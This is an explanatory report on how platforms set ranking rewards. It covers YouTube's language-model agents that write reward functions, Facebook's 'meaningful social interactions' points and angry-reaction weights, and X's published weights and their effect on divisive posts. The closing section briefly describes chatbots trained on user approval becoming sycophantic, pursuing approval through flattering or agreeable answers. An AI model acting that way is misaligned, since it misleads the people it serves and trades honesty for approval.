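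Zhou and colleagues train separate estimates for saves and for views of related pins. A single setting controls the balance between them, and managers can change it without retraining. In a two-week test, one setting raised saves by 2.26% and lowered views of related pins by 0.21%. Another raised saves by 0.66% and views by 0.30%. Giving everyone the average of the weights the system had chosen produced no comparable gains, so the benefit came from fitting the weights to each request. The system optimises only the response to the current page, and Zhou and colleagues list the omission of retention as a limitation.

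### Reward functions written by AI agents

At Netflix and Pinterest, people propose each new reward and then test it. YouTube has language models do much of this work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that write new reward functions, train ranking models on them and run live experiments. The agents also redesign the ranking models and the training procedure.

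The researchers set the problem out at two levels:

- **Lower level:** given a configuration, which includes the reward function, find the model settings that best fit that reward.
- **Upper level:** find the configuration whose trained model does best on YouTube's north-star metrics, within limits such as the cost of training.

Ordinary training handles the lower level in hours. Engineers used to handle the upper level, which is much slower because the north-star metrics take days or weeks to respond. There are also around 100 signals a reward could include, such as watch time, survey answers and return visits.

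Two agents share the work and keep a common journal of everything they have tried. The offline agent runs every day, waking every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. When it works on rewards, it first queries YouTube's logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then writes a new reward as code.

The offline agent compares two rewards by checking how well the output of a model trained on each one matches separate signs of value, such as whether people went on to watch for a long time. It can't compare them by how accurately a model learns each one, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction, and so would score higher whether or not it was better for viewers.

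The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal using their offline scores and any live results, then runs experiments with the best ones on real users. It records the north-star metrics and ends experiments that no longer look promising. Its prompt includes guardrails, such as an instruction to keep a particular metric from rising by more than 1%. A guardrail in a prompt is weaker than a limit built into the optimiser, because it depends on the language model following it. Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results at the end.

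On their own, the agents mostly made tiny changes, such as proposing a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. The researchers had to tell them to try bolder changes too.

Two of the launches changed the reward. In one, the agent multiplied the existing formula by a new factor for whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site. In the other, the online agent adjusted four numbers in the reward over two weeks, after engineers had spent several months failing to find values that improved both of YouTube's main measures. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

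| Change to the reward | Effect across YouTube | Effect on the part of YouTube tested |
|---|---|---|
| New factor for active engagement | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four numbers adjusted | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The gains are small, as are most improvements to a system this mature. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of engineers' manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide measure, and 73% on the measure for the part tested. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months. The agents ran around 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for engineers working by hand.

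YouTube does not name the two measures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain is satisfaction and how much is extra viewing. Engineers chose these measures, so any flaw in them carries over to the agents' rewards.

Faster testing also makes lucky results more common. If 100 changes with no effect went through live tests, two or three would show a statistically significant gain. The usual protection is to retest each winner on new users before launching it.

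## Facebook: rewarding comments and reshares

While YouTube was refining how it counted viewing time, Facebook decided that its own ranking gave time too much weight. In January 2018 it changed how it ranked the News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the system would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially between friends and family, and would show less from publishers and businesses. Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

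Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site.

Staff also had a business reason, which became public in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never fully explained the decline, but came to suspect that professionally made content, particularly video, contributed to it.

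Concern for users' well-being and concern about a fall in comments are compatible motives. As one employee put it in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But a company learns about well-being by asking people how they feel, and Facebook instead built its new target from counts of actions such as comments.

### How many likes a comment was worth

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to them. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected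 how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which was the company's business concern.

These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or so. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz give different points for event replies.)

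Suppose the system, which ranks posts by their predicted interactions, is choosing between a friend's baby photo and a stranger's furious post about a local school:

| | Baby photo | School post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a reaction emoji | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 3% |
| Expected points before the closeness multiplier | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The school post gets 0.90 of its 1.25 points from a 3% chance of a comment, and a five-word insult counts as much as a kind comment of the same length. Because the post comes from a stranger, the closeness multiplier cuts its score to about 0.38, which puts the photo first. But if a friend reshares the post and the system treats a comment on it as an interaction with that friend, the post keeps its full 1.25 points and ranks above the photo.

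Facebook also rewarded what it called "downstream MSI", the shares and comments a post was likely to collect as people passed it on. If the viewer has a 2% chance of resharing the school post, and her reshare would bring in 40 points from other people, that adds 0.8 to the post's score. The system can then show her a post mainly because of how her friends would respond to it.

### Early results

Facebook found in tests in August 2018 that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, citing a research note from November 2019, reports that people spent more time looking at the News Feed. Both reports can be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, such as watching videos, but together they make the change look like less of a sacrifice.

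The benefits did not appear everywhere or last long. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. By the end of September, Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. But according to one internal memo, people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. The part of the change that favoured friends may therefore have worked as intended, while the rewards for comments and reshares worked against it.

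### What publishers and political parties did

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best on the platform. A list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

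BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern in their own data. In November 2018 they reported that links to each of 14 popular publishers, including BuzzFeed, got more clicks when the posts drew more negative comments. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since upsetting news may attract both. Even so, the correlation gives publishers a reason to cover more upsetting news.

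Political parties described the same pressure. In an April 2019 report on a research trip to Europe, Facebook staff wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Staff heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

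An outside analysis supports only part of this account. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Dominik Batorski, the founder of a social media analytics firm, examined the official pages of Poland's main parties. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas earlier a mixture of posts had spread widely. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Much of the political fighting took place on unofficial pages, which Batorski did not examine. His results are good evidence that negative posts spread more widely after 2018, but weak evidence that the largest parties changed their posts in response.

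Researchers who compared local party pages in the United States found that engagement with Republican pages rose on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but did not rise in the same way on Twitter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes one of the researchers, Kevin Reuning, as saying they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

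Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. He called this a "natural pattern". In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) dispute the word "natural", because people learn from the ranking system what to post. Formal models of how creators adapt support the general point that ranking influences what people post.

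### The angry reaction

Facebook had added five reaction emojis to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In 2017 it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", and staff took this as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace what happened next:

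| Date | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | Love and sad 2 |

One employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic political comment or anti-vaccine claims. Staff proposed giving less weight to the reactions linked to such posts. Managers rejected a worldwide version of the change at the last minute because they preferred not to treat emotions differently.

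Further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. This finding helped persuade Facebook to cut the weight of every reaction in 2020, and then to set the weight of the anger reaction to zero. Public relations also played a part. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which staff had asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

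After the weight on angry reactions went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content. Users were as active as before, which is not surprising because angry reactions were rare. People made about 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. They still affected what users saw because they were concentrated on particular posts.

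Even if every reaction to the school post were angry and every reaction to the baby photo were love, the school post would still score higher after the change because of its comments. Under the final weights, with the comment weight unchanged, the reshared school post scores 0.95 and the photo 0.68.

An emoji can also mean different things to different people. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to choose the angry reaction to show dislike, although at the time this would have made Facebook show similar posts more often. In Myanmar, people saw a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Until the 2020 changes, even a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

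### Penalties that were too small

Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by cutting their scores, often by half. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually moved a post far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, and it would take 22 halvings to bring it below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

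Facebook gave live video a weight multiplier of up to 600 to encourage people to use the new feature. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, it capped the multiplier at 60. Pinterest's cap on the reward from a single request avoids this kind of extreme.

### Removing the reward for further reshares

Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed showing fewer "deep reshares", posts that have passed through several people and often reach someone who does not know the original author. Others focused on the downstream prediction, which raised the scores of posts that people were likely to keep resharing.

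Early tests showed that reducing the role of this prediction for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both topics in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz do not give the size of the effect.

Staff planned a wider trial in countries at risk of violence, which they describe in Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. The software that identified political posts missed many of them in those countries, so removing the prediction only for political posts would leave gaps. The trial would last a month and compare three measures:

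- slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares
- lowering posts that had already passed through at least two reshares
- removing the downstream prediction for every topic

Each measure applies regardless of what a post says. Staff saw this as an advantage because the company would not have to judge individual posts. But useful posts also spread less, so the plan included measuring the effect on "essential content".

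In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change beyond political and health posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A proposal meant to correct a fault in MSI therefore had to pass a test based on MSI. Meta similarly limited how much revenue its anti-scam team could cost the company.

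In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive topics had come to outweigh the benefits.

### Facebook's reply

Facebook told staff in a 2021 internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that research on well-being had "heavily" driven the 2018 change. It argued that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. The company accepted that, as a side effect, people who saw more from friends and family would also see more from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

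These are good arguments against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but the 2018 change could still have made it worse. Zuckerberg also called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook promotes anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry posts. But the weights could favour angry posts even if nobody at the company intended or liked that result.

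### The 2020 election experiments

Academic researchers working with Meta ran two experiments around the US election of November 2020 and published them in *Science* in July 2023. Both used random assignment, so they are much stronger evidence about individual users than the internal correlations.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes the other experiment, which removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen US users for three months. These users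 saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news.

| | Newest posts first | No reshares |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on Facebook | Fell | Fell |
| Political content seen | Rose | Fell |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Rose | Fell |
| Measured political polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

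Turning off ranking and removing reshares thus had opposite effects on untrustworthy content. This fits the internal finding that much of the misinformation spread through reshares, and it counts against the idea that a chronological feed would have solved the problem. Guess reported "limited evidence" that the feed changes affected people's political attitudes or their behaviour off the platform (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

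Both experiments compared Facebook's 2020 ranking with other feeds, not with the ranking it used in 2017, so neither reversed the 2018 change. They also changed the feeds of only some users. Publishers and parties were still writing for everyone else, so the experiments could not detect the effects of what publishers and parties had learned to post. Three months may also be too short to change political views that people have held for years.

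Researchers disagree about whether Facebook's emergency measures affected the results. The company introduced what it called "break glass" measures before and after election day, including limits on live videos that might concern the election. According to a press report quoted by Media Matters, Zuckerberg agreed several days after the vote to give more weight to Facebook's quality scores for news publishers. This made large mainstream outlets more visible.

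A change to ranking weights affects people with a ranked feed but not people who see the newest posts first. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed more reliable than usual, an experiment comparing the two feeds would exaggerate how much worse the chronological one is. It could also miss harm that the normal ranking does to attitudes. But the extra weight for news quality came after the election, so it cannot explain results from the weeks before. In the reshare experiment both groups had ranked feeds, so the measures should have distorted the comparison less, though they may have left fewer harmful reshares to remove. The safest conclusion is that the feed changes tested had little effect on attitudes during one unusual election.

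### What Facebook ranks for now

Meta publishes an explanation of how Facebook ranks posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The system uses more than 100 prediction models and is meant to make the app valuable to people "in the long-term". Like YouTube's system, it also predicts survey answers, in this case about whether a post was "worth your time".

Meta sorts the main predictions into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable, and it uses those in the top group most often. That group includes the chance that someone will "meaningfully interact" with a post and the number of further comments the post will get if that person comments on or shares it. The prediction of whether a post will be worth someone's time is in the middle group. The ideas behind the 2018 change therefore remain an important part of the system, now alongside many other signals.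 Facebook also shows less news than it used to, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

The ranking has also led to legal disputes. In complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Haugen's lawyers argued that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by presenting MSI as a move away from engagement. Gizmodo reports that the company contested her claims. State attorneys general, families and school districts have since sued over harms they attribute to platforms' algorithms. Moehring and colleagues note that judges in these cases have to decide how far free-speech law and Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, also cover how platforms rank posts.

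Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish their weights and the measures they use to judge their own product teams. They also want each platform to exclude some users from design changes for at least a year, so that slow effects can be detected. Meta lists its predictions but not their weights, so outsiders cannot work out how many likes a comment is worth today. X, formerly Twitter, has published some of its weights.

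## X: a feed's published weights and what they promote

X's main feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. The company first published code for it in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In May 2026 it released the code of a replacement built around one large neural network. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The May release included the ranking formula but not the numbers in it, which X added in August.

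Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company can run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But they can't check whether the live site uses the published settings, and several of Slashdot's readers doubted that it does. The weights are therefore best read as X's statement of what it rewards.

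### About sixty predictions and one score

Each time X builds a feed from scratch, it gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each post, a model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions about this particular viewer, such as how likely she is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it. X then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

score = Σ (weight of an action × probability that this viewer takes it)

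For viewing time, the predicted number of seconds takes the place of the probability. These are the main weights from August 2026:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
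| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists all of these. A developer's separate reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives the same figures for likes, replies, copied links, viewing time and reports. Social Media Today reports the same four penalties, rounded to whole numbers.

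The score is an expected reward, with each action earning its weight in points.

A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, but X does not necessarily value it 40 times as much. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how often people take each action. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, each prediction adds 0.01 to the score. With equal weights, the chance of a copied link would hardly affect the ranking.

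In 2023 a like also had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had 13.5 (*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*) and a report had −369 (Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*). A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and ten times as much in August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once soon after publishing it.

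### A popular post against a provocative one

Suppose X has to choose between a museum's photo of a restored bicycle and a post saying that cyclists deserve to be run over. Leaving out the other predictions, the August weights give these scores:

| | Museum photo | Post about cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.03% |
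| Points from likes | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Points from replies | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Points from reports | −0.023 | −0.070 |
| Score | 0.077 | 0.145 |

The post about cyclists ranks above the photo, although it would get less than a third as many likes and three times as many reports. Its chance of a report would have to roughly double, to about 0.06%, for the photo to rank higher.

Most of the cyclist post's score comes from replies. The formula gives a reply that calls the author a monster the same weight as one that thanks her. Facebook's 2018 points system treated comments in much the same way. The post about cyclists would have scored three times as much as the photo under the 2023 weights, compared with just under twice as much under the August 2026 weights.

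Before it fills the feed, X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. If the post about cyclists came from a stranger and the photo from an account the viewer follows, the post's score would fall to 0.109, which is still higher than the photo's.

X also reduces the scores of an author's posts after the first in the same batch. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%. If the post about cyclists were its author's third in the batch, its score would fall to 0.063 and it would rank below the photo. A further step demotes posts that are too similar to others in the feed.

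X moves posts with negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts. As a form of exploration, it can also lift one post to around 15th or 16th place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers.

### "One report cancels 468 likes"

The weights apply to predictions about what one viewer will do. After the August release, many people mistakenly treated them as points for actions people had already taken, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

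X's formula scores a post for each visitor using estimates of how likely she is to like it, report it or respond in other ways. It contains no running total of likes or reports. Suppose 50 people who dislike the museum agree to report its photo. When another visitor opens the app, X estimates how likely she is to report the photo. If her chance is still 0.01% and her other probabilities haven't changed, the photo still scores 0.077 for her. If every report instead subtracted 234 points, the photo would lose 11,700 points and need 23,400 likes to recover.

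The 50 reports could still do damage in other ways. X might train its model on them, leading it to predict more reports from similar viewers, or a moderation system might act on them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes this point too, and warns against concluding that organised reporting has no effect.

The number 468 applies to the predicted chances of a report and a like, which X uses to choose what to show before the viewer has reacted. For a given viewer, an extra 0.01 percentage points on the chance of a report lowers a post's score as much as an extra 4.68 percentage points on the chance of a like raises it. If the predictions are accurate, one expected report cancels out 468 expected likes in the ranking over many displays.

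### What the ranked feed amplified in 2023

The weights alone aren't enough to tell which posts people end up seeing. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured this with 806 American users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed, hiding the page while it ran. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They then showed each participant the tweets from both sets in random order and asked about each one.

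Comparing two feeds for the same person matters because people choose whom to follow. A user who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in any feed, so only the difference between the two feeds can be due to the ranking. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. These were some of the differences, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with newest first |
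|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants political tweets like this | −0.18 |

If ratings of anger followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of the tweets in the other feed. The language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets and gave broadly similar results, so the findings do not depend only on how participants read their own feeds.

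Readers of the ranked feed felt more of all four emotions the study measured: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Anger increased the most. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring people back.

The last two rows of the table matter most for judging the reward. Participants said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the simple chronological feed, and they liked its tweets overall only slightly more. These results count against the defence that the ranking promotes hostile political posts because people enjoy them. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the ranking was much better at getting people to engage than at finding what they said they wanted.

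The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated 20 tweets one after another, which is not how people normally read a feed. The comparison could also understate the effect of ranking. If authors had already learned to write angrier tweets because those did well, the chronological feed would contain more of them too.

A snapshot like this also can't establish whether the effects last. The Facebook experiments of 2020 found no significant change in polarisation, but a 2023 experiment on X did find a change in political opinions. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked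 one increased their engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

Moving people off the ranked feed had no comparable effect, possibly because people follow accounts they discover there and keep seeing those accounts after they switch it off. Milli and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their own comparison.

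### Ranking by what users say they want

An alternative is to reward what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this on the tweets they had already collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if the participant did not, and 0 if the participant was indifferent. They then took the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20, breaking ties at random.

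Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

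People would be less angry under the new ranking, but they might also hear less from people who disagree with them. If a Democrat rates a rude tweet about Republicans as 1 and a polite Republican tweet as 0, the new ranking puts the rude tweet higher.

When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues chose those that were not hostile to political opponents, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own political side. With only three possible ratings, many tweets are tied, so a tie-breaking rule can change much of the feed without overruling anyone's stated preference.

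These results come from a pool of about 20 tweets per person, around half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents if the pool contained more of them. X could search a far larger pool, but it would usually have to predict users' answers, as YouTube does.

Another approach is to ask people about their values once instead of asking about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and a language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The order of posts in the resulting feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement-ranked feeds, which gave more prominence to individualistic values.

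### Replies to posts that clash with users' values

A larger study of values on X points to replies as the source of the problem. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They completed a survey covering 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow.

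Posts in the Following feed tended to match users' stated values. But the more a post clashed with those values, the more likely the algorithm was to promote it into For You (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Epstein thinks the algorithm learned more from them than from more common actions. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, that people engage more with content they disagree with, is too broad because this mismatch appeared mainly in replies.

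Even a small share of replies could matter because the published weights count a reply more heavily than a like. Suppose that of 1,000 interactions, 68 are replies and the other 932 are likes. With the 2023 weights, the replies are worth 918 points and the likes 466, so replies supply about two-thirds of the total. With the August 2026 weights, the replies are worth 340 points, or about 42% of the total. X may have used different weights in autumn 2024, but with any weights in this range, replies would supply far more than 6.8% of the total.

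The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein said X might contain more right-wing content overall, or Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with, but he did not want to speculate further.

The study is observational, so it can't establish how much of the mismatch came from the weight on replies, though an A/B test of that weight could. The data are also nearly two years older than the ranking code X published in August 2026. They are good evidence that in 2024 X's feed promoted posts that clashed with users' values, but they don't measure the current system.

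### The boost for friends' posts

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted much of this diagnosis. On 18 August 2026 he wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), and that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. He said this was no longer true, because in July X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. By his account, this cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

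Reports from July described the change differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, wrote that X was favouring posts by people who follow each other. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a boost for users' replies under their friends' posts. The August code fits Hutchinson's description. It gives a bonus to original posts, but not replies or reposts, when the viewer and the author follow each other.

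The code also differs from Bier's figure of a 15-fold boost, which would raise the usual reply weight of 5 to 75. The code adds 15 to that weight, raising it to 20, or four times the usual value. Bier may have been speaking loosely, or the live system may have had a different setting from the published one.

Here is what the published version does to the two posts:

| | Museum photo | Post about cyclists |
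|---|---|---|
| Author is not a mutual follower | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Author is a mutual follower | 0.227 | 0.745 |

If a friend posted the bicycle photo and a stranger posted about cyclists, the photo now ranks well above the stranger's post. The boost does not lower that post's score, so it reduces ragebait only by putting friends' posts ahead of it. If a friend wrote the post about cyclists, the boost raises its score more than the photo's, because the post is more likely to get a reply.

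Bier did not explain how X defined or measured ragebait. A tenfold cut is large for this mechanism alone. X generally fills a feed with 35 posts, so if ten of them were ragebait, other posts would have to replace nine of them. That could happen for someone with many friends who post often, and the effect might grow over time as she wrote fewer angry replies for the model to learn from. Someone without mutual followers would get no direct benefit. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports Bier's claim but adds, "My feed suggests otherwise". One reporter's feed is weak evidence too, and a randomised comparison from X would settle the matter.

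### Changes from October to December 2026

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the recommendation system. One improves its predictions of how long people will look at a post, and the other identifies posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X did not explain how it would introduce the changes or how heavily it would weight them relative to existing signals.

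Viewing time could already affect scores more than its tiny weight suggests. If the predicted seconds enter the August formula without rescaling, 30 seconds of expected viewing add 0.12, which is more than the museum photo's total score. Rewarding viewing time favours long posts, as it did on YouTube, while rewarding finishing favours short ones, so the result depends on the weights that X has not explained.

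X also kept changing its existing weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* compares successive releases of the code up to early December. The penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72, and the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so the penalty is now slightly weaker relative to likes. An expected "not interested" cancelled about 86 expected likes in August and now cancels about 79. The weight of a report is still −234, so its ratio to the weight of a like has fallen to about 331, and even the correct version of the 468 figure is out of date.

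A more important change concerns posts that push people to reply, share or click. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned in 2023 that publishing ranking code could help people game it. After the August release, Social Media Today advised readers that the best way to reach more people on X was to optimise for re-sharing. On 19 November X began using its Grok AI system to label posts that push for these reactions. X says of the label for replies, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline."

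If the post about cyclists had this label, it would lose its 0.2 points for replies. Its score under the August weights would then be −0.055, and X would rank it below every post with a positive score. But the label is for posts that push people to reply, and a post can make people furious without asking them anything. The rule also may not be in force. Mick found that X now looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed, which suggests that it uses them, but the final switch is not in the public code.

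The December code contains another rule that X has built but left switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. A post with 1,000 likes, for example, would trigger the cut at 71 reposts. X calls this measure "negativity". Unlike the main formula, it would count what people had already done.

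## Chatbots trained on users' approval

X can only rank posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot writes its own text, so its reward can affect every sentence it produces. No engineer can write a formula for a good reply to someone thinking of leaving her job, but most people can say which of two replies they like better. Companies therefore train chatbots on people's judgements, using approval as a proxy for quality.

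Chatbots trained on users' approval can become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through "overly flattering or agreeable" answers.

### How ratings become a reward

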